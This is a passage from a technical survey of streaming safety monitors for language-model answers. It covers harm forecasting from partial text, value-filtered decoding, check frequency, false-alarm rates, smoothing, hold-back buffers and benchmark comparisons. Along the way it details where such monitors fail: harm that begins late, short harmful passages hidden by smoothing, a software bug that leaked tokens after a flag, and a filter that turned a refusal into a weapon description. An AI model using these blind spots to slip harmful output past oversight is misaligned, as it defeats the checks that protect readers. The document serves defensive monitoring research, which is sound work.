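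Adding a monitor also changes the expected harm of an opening. Suppose that the expected harm is 0.25 for the model alone, and that a later check stops 90% of the harmful continuations before the reader sees them. With the check, the expected harm to the reader is 0.025. If developers train a forecaster on what readers of the monitored product saw, it will learn to predict 0.025. If someone then removes the check because the forecasts look so low, ten times as much harm will reach readers.

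### A test for forecasts

A correct forecast shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If $V_t$ is the expected harm after $t$ tokens, then

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

where the average is over the next token that the model might write. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Suppose the forecast at token 219 of the poaching answer is 0.25. With probability 0.25, the next word is "However", which raises the forecast to 0.88. Otherwise the forecast falls to 0.04. The average is 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.25, so the forecasts are consistent. The jump to 0.88 isn't a fault, because nobody could have known which word would come. If the monitor had given 0.02 at token 219 and the same two forecasts afterward, the 0.02 would have been too low, because the risk was already predictable.

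This makes the test useful for finding horizon effects. A chess program that scores a doomed queen as safe will lower its score once the capture falls within its search depth. Similarly, if a monitor's scores tend to rise after a certain kind of opening, its earlier scores were too low as forecasts. The test doesn't apply to monitors that measure only present harm, since their scores should rise when harm appears. Passing the test is also not enough, because a monitor that gives every prefix 0.5 passes until the end of the answer. Developers also have to compare the forecasts with final labels.

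Nikulkov turns the test into a training method called temporally coherent reward modeling. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and use only its score at the last token. The scores before that are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual loss. If $r_t$ is the score at token $t$ and $r_T$ is the score at the end, they are

$$\sum_{t<T}(r_t - r_T)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t<T}(r_t - r_{t+1})^2$$

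The first penalty pulls every score toward the final one. Since the same prefix can lead to different endings, the model does best by predicting the average final score. The second penalty pulls each score toward the next, which enforces the consistency condition one token at a time. In both, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by moving later scores toward earlier ones, even when new text justified a change.

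The method made half-finished answers much easier to judge. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer of a pair.

| Base model | First half only, ordinary training | First half only, with penalties | Complete answers, ordinary training | Complete answers, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
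| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

Nikulkov also found that the intermediate scores were only approximately true expectations of the final score. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the predictions were too cautious. The score also often jumped at the last token, which marks the end of the answer. Nikulkov expected this, because the model could still add something wrong until that marker appears. These reward models measure general quality, but the same problem applies to harmlessness, because an answer that has been harmless for 300 tokens could still become harmful before it ends.

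### Filtering tokens by value

Einbinder and colleagues use forecasts to choose tokens instead of stopping answers. Their method, value-filtered decoding, works with the probability that the finished answer will be safe, which is one minus the expected harm if every answer counts as either safe or unsafe. For each new token, it does the following:

1. Draw a candidate token from the language model.
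2. Predict the probability that the answer will end safely if it continues with this token.
3. Accept the candidate if the prediction is at least a threshold $c$.
4. Otherwise draw up to 39 more and accept the first that passes. If none does, take the one with the highest prediction.

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their chances of a safe ending are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. With $c = 0.6$, the filter removes the most likely token and chooses the others with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of a safe ending rises from 0.57 to 0.84, even if the filter does nothing afterward. Earlier methods raise or lower the probability of every token according to its value, so they alter the model's writing even when nothing is wrong.

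Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the predictions are exact and some token always passes, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe ending, and this chance never falls below $c$. Filtering can't lower the chance because each step removes only the tokens with the lowest values, which can't reduce the average. But the second condition can fail on a request that usually leads to harm, because there may be no opening word that brings the chance of a safe answer up to $c$.

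They also prove a limit on needless changes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unfiltered answers would end safely and that $c$ is 0.5. Some answers will fall below 0.5 at some point. If the predictions are exact, more than half of those will end unsafely. Since only 100 answers end unsafely in total, fewer than 100 safe ones can ever fall below the threshold, which is at most 11% of the 900. In general, if a share $s$ of the answers to a prompt would be safe, the filter interferes with at most

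$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

of the safe ones.

In the tests, the predicted chances of safety differed from the actual frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They collected 1,000 answers, kept the safe ones and recorded the lowest predicted chance of safety that each received. To interfere with at most 5% of safe answers, they chose a threshold that slightly fewer than 5% of these lowest predictions fell below. This works with any predictor, however poor, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. But a poor predictor requires a lower threshold, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much harm gets through.

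On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, 84% of the unfiltered answers were harmless. The filter gave these results:

| Permitted share of safe answers changed | Harmless answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 63.6% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44.2% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 31.4% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 12.8% | 45 |

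The filter made no measurable difference to safety under the strictest limit on needless changes. With a limit of 45%, it removed more than half of the harmful answers but changed 56% of all answers. About two thirds of the changed answers would have been safe anyway. Changed answers aren't necessarily worse, and the share of answers that the judge found helpful fell only from 50% to 43% between limits of 5% and 65%, which could be partly due to chance. The methods that reweight every token changed every answer.

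The filter also worked better when the predictions were bad. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the values and compared the filter with controlled decoding, one of the reweighting methods. The filter gave more harmless answers in 14 of 15 settings. A hard threshold is less sensitive to noise because an error matters only if it moves a value across the threshold.

The same judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the training answers and graded the results, so the filter may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. The judge agreed with people on 256 of 280 examples.

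Filtering sometimes made a safe answer unsafe. In one example from Einbinder and colleagues, a user asks about petrol bombs and the unfiltered model declines to help. The filter rejects one word of the refusal, and the new continuation describes the device. Either a prediction error or chance could cause this. A token with a 60% chance of leading to a safe answer passes a threshold of 0.6, but still leads to an unsafe one 40% of the time.

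On HH-RLHF, the predictor ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one 95% of the time using its scores from the first quarter of the text, and 96% of the time using those from the last quarter. The small difference suggests that few answers in this dataset seemed harmless at first and turned harmful later, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would handle such answers.

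### Reasoning about what comes next

FreoStream, the monitor from Wang and colleagues that rechecks a flag before blocking, forecasts in words instead of with a number. To train it, the researchers cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o summarize the likely continuation, then argue whether the whole text was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded summaries that didn't match and arguments that reached the wrong verdict.

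The reasoning step also reduced needless refusals when the monitor checked answers from a different model, DeepSeek-R1. The average refusal rate on sensitive but harmless requests was 9.4% with the step and 20.9% without it, while the share of successful attacks was about the same, at 6.4% and 6.5%. The full method also improved larger monitors. On the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, it lowered needless refusals from 16.7% to 6.9% and successful attacks from 17.9% to 7.9%, though the drop in successful attacks also reflects a change in how Wang and colleagues trained the underlying monitor.

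FreoStream forecasts only after the ordinary monitor raises a flag, so its forecasts can cancel an alarm but can't warn of harm that comes late. At token 219 of the poaching answer, nothing has triggered the ordinary monitor, so FreoStream makes no forecast. It does help with the bleach answer, where a forecast of the correction could keep the monitor from stopping the answer after the false claim.

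Each forecast is also a single summary, written under instructions to describe likely continuations instead of rare ones. If 5% of the continuations are harmful, a typical summary will describe one of the other 95%. The second model can reason for up to 1,024 tokens while the language model keeps writing, so a product that shows text immediately may display more of a harmful answer before the block takes effect. Wang and colleagues report that the total running time increased only slightly, but they don't report how much harmful text readers would have seen before the block.

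### Does looking ahead remove the horizon?

If rollouts end after a fixed number of steps, they have a horizon of their own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, calculated how much this can cost an AI agent that chooses actions by looking $k$ steps ahead. For a task of $H$ steps in which no single step is worth more than $R_{\max}$, they prove that there are environments where the agent falls short of the best possible result by at least

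$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

The proof divides the task into segments of $k+1$ steps. At the start of each, the agent chooses between two paths that look identical for $k$ steps. On the next step, one path gives a reward of $R_{\max}$ and the other gives none. The agent can't see that far ahead, so it breaks the tie with a rough score for the immediate action. The proof sets this score to favor the wrong path, so the agent makes the same mistake in every segment.

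Looking further ahead reduces an agent's worst-case loss but eliminates it only when the agent can see to the end of the task, much as deeper search in chess moves the horizon without removing it. In a task of 101 steps, an agent can miss up to 50 rewards if it looks one step ahead, 10 if it looks nine steps ahead, and two if it looks 49 steps ahead. In a task of 1,001 steps, an agent that looks nine steps ahead can miss up to 100.

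This is a worst case, in an environment without randomness where the important rewards always lie just beyond the agent's lookahead. In other environments, even a little lookahead can help a lot. Wang, Wu and colleagues also construct environments where an agent that scores only the next action gets no reward, while one step of lookahead is enough to get the best possible result.

Experiments with short lookahead have had mixed results. In *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), language models judged unfinished work with and without seeing three further steps. On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, seeing the extra steps raised the correlation between the models' judgments and human ratings from 0.13 to 0.29. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.38, although another measure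 of accuracy improved slightly. The first wrong step in a mathematics problem usually scored about as well as a correct one, and the difference became clear only a few steps later.

Because a single answer has an end, a monitor can run its rollouts to the last token. They can then reach harm that appears late in the answer, but they can still miss harm that is unlikely. Sixteen complete rollouts will usually miss anything that happens in fewer than one continuation in 25. If only one in 1,000 openings like the poaching answer's leads to instructions, the rollouts will almost certainly contain none, and the monitor will pass the answer that does go on to give them. Its forecast of nearly zero will be close to the true probability, but that isn't a reason to stop checking.

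A monitor needs less foresight than an agent because it can still stop the answer later. Suppose it checks the poaching answer every 20 tokens with rollouts of 50 tokens, and needs 20 tokens of instructions to recognize them. At token 200, its rollouts reach token 250, so it could get a warning 20 tokens before the harm begins. But if only a quarter of the continuations turn to instructions, the forecast is about 0.25, and the monitor still needs a rule for acting on it. The product could instead hold back the next 50 tokens until the monitor has checked them. That delays the text by a second, but the monitor then checks the one continuation the reader would get.

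## How often should a monitor check, and how much text should it hold back?

Holding back 50 tokens protects readers of the poaching answer if the monitor detects the instructions within those 50 tokens. The delay a product needs depends on how often the monitor scores the text and how many bad scores it takes to stop an answer. Frequent checks catch harm sooner but cause more false alarms.

### Four schedules

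Suppose a model writes a harmless 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, in 25 sentences of 20 tokens each. Each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other checks.

| When the monitor checks | Number of checks | New text at each check | Tokens processed if every check rereads the answer | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every token | 500 | 1 token (0.02 s) | 125,250 | 39% |
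| After every sentence | 25 | 20 tokens (0.4 s) | 6,500 | 2.5% |
| After every 100 tokens | 5 | 100 tokens (2 s) | 1,500 | 0.5% |
| At the end | 1 | 500 tokens (10 s) | 500 | 0.1% |

A monitor can avoid the rereading if it stores its intermediate results, as the first Anthropic classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues report that those classifiers, including a separate one for users' requests, still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

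Probes need far less computation than a separate classifier because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. The computation a probe needs is therefore no reason to check less often than every token.

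Checking during the answer also saves computation when the answer is harmful, because the model stops writing early. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test set.

Fixed-length blocks are easy to implement, but they can end anywhere, including after the words "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. Checking at the end of each sentence avoids most such cuts. But a table or a piece of code may run for hundreds of tokens without a full stop, so a sentence-based monitor also needs a maximum block length.

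### How false alarms add up

If each check wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $a$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent checks is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a = 0.001$, this gives the 39% and 2.5% in the table. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, a monitor that checks every token needs a rate of at most 0.002% per check, while one that checks every sentence needs at most 0.04%. The operator can lower the per-check rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more harm.

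The operator could instead require two alarms in a row before stopping an answer. A 500-token answer has 499 pairs of neighboring tokens, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of producing two false alarms, so the chance of stopping a harmless answer falls from 39% to about 0.05%.

The price is a later stop. If the monitor flags each harmful token with probability $q$, independently of the others, the first alarm comes after $1/q$ harmful tokens on average, and two in a row come after

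$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

For $q = 0.9$, the average rises from 1.1 tokens to 2.3, which hardly matters. For $q = 0.5$, it rises from 2 to 6. Requiring two alarms in a row causes the most misses when the harmful passage is short. If a passage has only three harmful tokens, such as a house number and a street name, a monitor with $q = 0.5$ catches it 88% of the time if one alarm is enough and 38% of the time if it needs two in a row.

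### Why real errors come in runs

The prefix at token 101 is the prefix at token 100 plus one token. If the words "how to overdose" mislead a monitor, they will probably keep misleading it until later words make the purpose clear. The monitor's errors at successive tokens are therefore correlated, which makes the calculation above wrong in two ways.

Suppose the monitor still gives a false alarm at 0.1% of tokens, but the alarms come in runs of ten. There is then one run in every 10,000 tokens, so about 5% of 500-token answers contain one, compared with 39% when false alarms are independent. But requiring two alarms in a row would prevent almost no false stops, because every run is longer than that. The operator would have to require eleven in a row, which delays every correct stop by at least ten tokens.

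In practice, a monitor's errors on prefixes of the same answer seem to be strongly correlated. In the experiment by Li, Sheng and colleagues, checking every prefix instead of the whole answer raised false positives from about 7% to 37%. If each check had an independent 7% error rate, the false positive rate would have passed 37% after seven checks, and an ordinary answer has far more than seven prefixes. The comparison is rough because the 7% applies to finished text, but it suggests that the false alarms were concentrated in certain answers.

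An operator therefore can't calculate the false-positive rate for whole answers from the rate per check. To measure it, the operator has to run the monitor on harmless answers with the schedule and stopping rule that the product will use. Yu and colleagues measured the rate this way and found that SentGuard flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers at some point, across five test sets.

### What smoothing costs

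Averaging scores over recent tokens also removes isolated false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues tried different window lengths in training, windows of about 16 tokens let the fewest attacks through, and both much shorter and much longer ones did worse. In use, their probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average. If $s_t$ is the score at token $t$, the smoothed score is

$$m_t = (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1} + \lambda s_t$$

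where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old scores lose their influence. The monitor has to store only one number between tokens, while a window requires all the recent scores.

Smoothing makes short harmful passages harder to catch. Suppose again that harmless tokens score 0.1, harmful ones score 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A 16-token window then needs eight harmful tokens to reach the threshold, and a 64-token window needs 32. A moving average with $\lambda = 2/17$, a common equivalent of a 16-token window, needs six. A five-token harmful passage raises the smoothed score to at most 0.35 with the 16-token window and 0.47 with the moving average, so neither monitor flags it.

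The best window length therefore depends on the kind of harm. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on attempts to extract detailed information about weapons, which takes many sentences to convey, but a private address can fit in five tokens. A product that must prevent both harms could smooth the scores for weapons and use a separate monitor without smoothing for personal data.

### Holding text back

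Exposure also depends on how much of the written text the product keeps off the screen. Suppose the monitor needs $r$ harmful tokens to recognize harm and checks every $s$ tokens, while the display always stays $b$ tokens behind the model. In the worst case, the harm becomes recognizable just after a check, and the alarm comes $s - 1$ tokens later. If the check itself takes no time, the reader has by then seen at most

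$$\max(0,\ r + s - 1 - b)$$

harmful tokens. With $r = 20$ and no buffer, this is 20 tokens for checks at every token and 39 for checks at every twentieth. A hold-back buffer of 20 tokens reduces these numbers to 0 and 19. At 50 tokens a second, the reader gets the text 0.4 seconds late, and the delay doesn't grow as the answer continues.

SentGuard, the monitor of Yu and colleagues, uses a buffer that holds whole sentences:

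1. The model writes a sentence into the buffer, where the reader can't see it.
2. When the sentence ends, SentGuard reads the request and everything written so far, including the new sentence.
3. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer.
4. If SentGuard finds no harm, the product shows the sentence that it has just checked. Otherwise, the product withholds the sentence and blocks or revises the answer.

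The third step saves most of the waiting. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds per answer. Running the checks while the model writes added only 36 milliseconds, for the final check, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At those speeds, the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the model finishes the next piece before the check ends, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

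These figures leave out the wait for the first sentence. If that sentence has 60 tokens and the model writes 20 tokens a second, the reader looks at an empty screen for three seconds. Holding back a fixed number of tokens instead would avoid this, but the monitor would then have to judge unfinished sentences.

To train SentGuard to judge partial answers, Yu and colleagues built a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. From harmful answers, they took more prefixes that end near the sentence where the harm first appears. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete answers caught 54% of harmful answers by the end of the first sentence, while the version also trained on partial answers caught 83%. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, so part of the gain may come from flagging more answers overall, including harmless ones.

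### Is the end of a sentence a quiet point?

A monitor that waits for the end of a sentence before judging the text is like a chess program that waits for the end of an exchange before scoring the position.

Some evidence that complete passages are easier to judge comes from work on reward models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, had language models write answers in segments, with a reward model deciding which segments to keep. They ended a segment wherever the model was unsure how to continue. Their measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the next token, where $v$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary:

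$$\mathcal{H}(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. It tends to be low within a phrase and to rise where a new phrase begins. The reward model's scores for full answers agreed better with its scores for segments that ended at these points than with its scores for fixed-length segments.

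Li, Wang and colleagues also tried ending segments at full stops. The table shows the results with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023.

| Segments end at | Reward score of finished answers | GPT-4's rating, out of 10 | Runs of the language model per answer | Runs of the reward model per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 12.17 | 7.66 | 568 | 29 |
| Full stops | 13.44 | 7.80 | 880 | 39 |

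Judging the text at full stops gave slightly better answers but required 55% more language model runs. Full stops seem to be reasonable places to judge a text, although this comparison measured the quality of finished answers, not the accuracy of the intermediate scores.

How much of the answer the reward model has read also matters. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) scored answers of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32, regardless of where sentences ended. On 50 prompts, the correlation between the partial score and the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Part of this rise is inevitable, because the first three blocks contain most of the final text. A correlation of 0.97 also doesn't rule out rare reversals, since it would hardly change if one answer in a thousand turned harmful in its last quarter.

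The end of a sentence is therefore a good place to judge what the text has already said, but it isn't quiet in the chess sense, because the next sentence can change the judgment. "Drinking bleach cures infections." is a complete sentence, and the next one overturns it. The harmless part of the poaching answer also ends with a full stop, just before "However". Li, Wang and colleagues even cut the text where the model is least certain of its next word. That uncertainty need not be about harm, but it makes these points unlikely to be quiet.

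Quiescence search looks further into unsettled positions only where a capture is possible. A text monitor could do something similar with SentGuard's three labels, "safe", "uncertain" and "unsafe". Yu and colleagues let operators treat "uncertain" as a reason either to stop or to keep monitoring. A product could also show safe sentences at once and hold each uncertain one until the monitor has checked the next sentence. One extra sentence would be enough for the claim about bleach, but other corrections may come too late.

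### Spending a limited number of checks

An accurate monitor may take too much computation to run at every checkpoint. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested how to use a small number of checks on AI-generated video, which their system shows to viewers in chunks as it produces them. A small network reads the video generator's internal state and scores every chunk in 1.8 milliseconds. If the score is high enough, the system holds the chunk while a larger model examines the pictures, which takes 322 milliseconds. The system stops the video only if the larger model finds harm.

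They counted exposure in harmful frames shown to the viewer, averaged over videos from unsafe requests.

| Chunks that the larger model checks | Frames it scores per harmless video (of 81) | Harmful frames shown, 81-frame video | Harmful frames shown, 249-frame video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.25 | 134.01 |
| Chosen at random | 4.8 | 37.20 | 116.49 |
| Chosen by the quick score | 5.3 | 2.35 | 8.78 |
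| All | 80.1 | 0.91 | 2.09 |

Choosing chunks by the quick score left less than a tenth as much exposure as choosing them at random, with about the same number of checks. A false alarm from the quick score delays the video by a third of a second instead of stopping it, so the operator can set the score's threshold low. The combined system interrupted only 0.4% of harmless videos.

The larger model also helped define which frames counted as harmful, and this could have favored it. But the ranking stayed the same when Cao and colleagues relabeled the videos with an unrelated model. In a separate audit, 50 people agreed with 96% of the original harm labels, though those labels missed 17% of the chunks that people considered harmful.

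The quick score worked much less well when harm came late. In one test, Cao and colleagues changed a harmless request to an unsafe one partway through the video. Viewers saw an average of 10.93 harmful frames with no defense, 9.66 with random checks, 6.63 with checks chosen using the quick score, and 1.48 with checks on every chunk. Cao and colleagues explain that the quick score reacts too slowly because the generator's stored state still reflects the harmless opening after the pictures have changed.

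Anthropic's system monitors text rather than video, but it also uses a probe to select what its larger classifier checks. If the probe reacts slowly to a turn like the one at token 220, the larger classifier may never check the harmful part. A few extra checks at fixed intervals, whatever the probe's score, would limit the damage but use some of the compute the probe saves.

### Settings in deployed products

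OpenAI's guardrails software offers the two extremes, a buffer for the whole answer or no buffer at all.

In NVIDIA's software, blocks overlap by 50 tokens by default, so any harmful passage up to that length falls entirely within at least one check. Without the overlap, a block boundary could split such a passage into two parts that each look harmless. But the software also shows each block of 200 tokens before checking it by default. If the monitor needs 20 tokens to recognize harm, the formula for exposure gives a worst case of 219 harmful tokens shown. The worst case falls to 19 if the operator has the software check each block first, but the reader then waits four seconds for the first words, and the rest arrives in bursts.

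Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's classifier that reads the whole conversation scores the answer in batches of tokens while the model writes. The system must also stop the output once the classifier flags it. When Sharma and colleagues invited outside testers to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, one report seemed to contain a method that worked on every test question. The cause was a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. The instructions in the poaching answer total only 81 tokens.

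A test that counted only the classifier's flags would have recorded these answers as successes. Measuring exposure requires a record of what reaches the reader's screen. Cunningham and colleagues likewise recommend testing the system end to end, because errors in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier.

Other products remove text that is already on the screen. In January 2025, the Guardian reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would start answering questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as free speech in China, then delete the answer and suggest another topic. Users had already read enough to tell others what the deleted answers said. Withdrawing dangerous text has the same weakness, although DeepSeek's deletions were political censorship rather than protection from harm.

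## How well do current monitors catch harm that starts late?

On standard tests, the best monitors catch more than nine in ten harmful answers, often within the first few dozen words. These results give little information about late harm, because it is rare in the test set with the clearest record of where the harm begins. A monitor could miss most of the late cases there and still get an excellent overall score.

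### What the timing measures reward

Researchers measure the timing of flags in several ways, but a monitor can score well on each of them without reacting quickly once harm begins.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| On time, late or missed | Whether the first flag comes by the end of the sentence where the harm begins, after that sentence, or never | Flagging before any harm appears, which also counts as on time |
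| Detection within $k$ sentences | The share of harmful answers that the monitor flags in their first $k$ sentences | Test answers that turn harmful early |
| Mean first detection | The average sentence in which the first flag comes, leaving out missed answers | Missing the answers that turn harmful late |
| Share of the answer read | How much of a harmful answer the monitor reads before it stops the answer | Early harm |
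| False positives at any prefix | The share of harmless answers that the monitor flags at least once | Short harmless answers |

Missing late harm can even improve a monitor's mean first detection. Suppose that nine of ten harmful answers turn harmful in the first sentence and one does so in the twentieth. A monitor that flags all ten as soon as the harm begins has a mean first detection of 2.9 sentences. If it misses the late one, the mean improves to 1.0 because missed answers are left out.

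A "sentence" can also be very short. Yu and colleagues, who use all but the first of these measures to test their monitor SentGuard, end a sentence at every comma and full stop, even in abbreviations and decimal numbers. Their sentences average about ten tokens, so detection within two sentences means detection within about 20 tokens.

### Does reading unfinished text cost accuracy?

A monitor that reads an answer while it is being generated could miss harm that it would catch in the finished text. The best evidence that such misses can be rare comes from FineHarm, a dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues built for their Streaming Content Monitor. It contains about 29,000 answers, 12,837 of them harmful. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful words. They kept a tenth of the data for testing.

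*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of monitor on the same data. Kelp reads the internal activations of the model writing the answer and keeps a running memory of how risky the text has been. It has only 20 million parameters and adds about half a millisecond per token.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 1.5 billion parameters | The finished answer | 1.7% | 1.9% |
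| Streaming Content Monitor, 1.5 billion | The answer as it grows | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | The answer as it grows | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Kelp, attached to a model with 7 billion | The answer as it grows | 0.9% | 3.6% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, a monitor that reads the answer as it is generated scores a few tenths of a percentage point lower than a classifier that reads the finished answer. The larger Streaming Content Monitor beat a finished-answer classifier of its own size, but that classifier was probably a weak baseline, since it missed 7.7% of harmful answers, far more than the smaller classifier did.

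Kelp missed about 12 of the roughly 1,280 harmful test answers, compared with 36 for the larger Streaming Content Monitor, but it raised more false alarms. The stopping rules may explain this. Kelp stops an answer at the first token it scores as harmful, while the Streaming Content Monitor stops at the fourth. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the four as consecutive, but the rule counts harmful tokens anywhere in the answer.

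FineHarm's answers come from a mixture of models. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that a monitor should be tested on answers from the model it will protect, so they also built StreamGuardBench, which contains 268,000 answers that ten open models wrote to requests from four safety test sets. They scored each monitor twice, once by its verdict at the last token and once by whether it flagged any token. On requests from the WildGuard dataset, Kelp's F1 was 0.846 by the first method and 0.833 by the second. ShieldHead, an earlier monitor that also uses activations, fell from 0.585 to 0.331. Llama Guard 3, a much larger monitor from Meta, had the best result on these requests after the researchers trained it on the same data. It scored 0.888 by the second method, but it did much worse than Kelp on another of the four sets.

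Neither score depends on when the flag comes. Li, Wu and colleagues also substituted a refusal for every answer Kelp flagged. This cut the share of harmful answers from Qwen3 8B, one of the ten models, from 16.5% to 2.0%, so Kelp missed about one harmful answer in eight. The calculation treats the rest as if the reader saw nothing harmful, even if Kelp flagged them only at the last word.

The same experiment included SafeDecoding, a method that makes a model's word choices safer but, according to Li, Wu and colleagues, affects only the first one or two tokens. It lowered the harmful share only to 14.4%, which they attribute to the unprotected text that follows. If they are right, the method has a horizon of two tokens. Their explanation is plausible, but the labels in StreamGuardBench cover whole answers, so they can't show whether the remaining harm began late.

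*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned a monitor for finished text into a streaming one without training it on labels for individual tokens. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at a time. The researchers picked about 32 features that were more active in harmful text than in harmless text, and their monitor stops an answer when a weighted sum of these features passes a threshold.

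NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming monitor Fang and colleagues tested against it. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the other monitor 63.7. NExT-Guard was three points behind on BeaverTails and about equal on the third set.

Part of the gap on SafeRLHF may come from different definitions of harm rather than from streaming. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest version of Qwen3Guard for finished text scores 70.5 on this set if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 64.2 if it counts as safe. Fang and colleagues chose their features using labels from public safety datasets, which could have brought NExT-Guard closer to SafeRLHF's policy.

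### How early do the flags come?

Kavumba and colleagues compared their forecasting monitor, StreamGuard, with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on the same 813 unsafe answers they used to compare training targets. Both monitors had eight billion parameters, and for both, a flag counted only after two unsafe scores in a row.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% (753) | 2.5% (20) | 4.9% (40) |
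| Qwen3Guard | 89.9% (731) | 2.2% (18) | 7.9% (64) |

StreamGuard missed 24 fewer answers. The two monitors wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless answers in XSTest, 4.5% and 4.6%, so StreamGuard doesn't seem to have caught more just by flagging everything more readily. Model size hardly mattered, since a StreamGuard with one billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 3, missed only 3.5% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones.

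Few flags on this set were late. When a monitor failed, it usually raised no flag at all. Late flags made up only a third of StreamGuard's failures and a fifth of Qwen3Guard's.

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard and seven other monitors on five datasets. On average across the datasets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. The next table shows results for six of the monitors on two of the datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardTest. Two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are general-purpose models that the researchers simply asked for a verdict. Newer models have since replaced both.

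| Monitor | BeaverTails: within 1 sentence | Within 6 | False positives | WildGuardTest: within 1 sentence | Within 6 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 76.3% | 93.2% | 7.9% | 83.5% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 64.6% | 89.4% | 10.8% | 33.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, finished text | 72.0% | 91.5% | 14.0% | 64.1% | 79.6% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard | 77.9% | 92.6% | 23.8% | 65.5% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
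| GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | 92.8% | 24.6% | 23.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.2% | 81.7% | 13.4% | 18.4% | 47.8% | 6.5% |

On BeaverTails, five of the six monitors catch about nine in ten harmful answers within six sentences. Only SentGuard does so on WildGuardTest, where the streaming version of Qwen3Guard catches two thirds. When the streaming version flags a WildGuardTest answer, its first flag comes in the thirteenth sentence on average, compared with between the second and third on BeaverTails.

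Part of the difference is due to answer length. SentGuard stopped harmful answers after 27% of their tokens on BeaverTails, which saved 64 tokens on average, and after 5% on WildGuardTest, which saved 451. This implies that harmful answers are roughly 90 tokens long in BeaverTails and 470 in WildGuardTest. Six sentences of ten tokens cover about two thirds of a typical BeaverTails answer and an eighth of a typical WildGuardTest answer.

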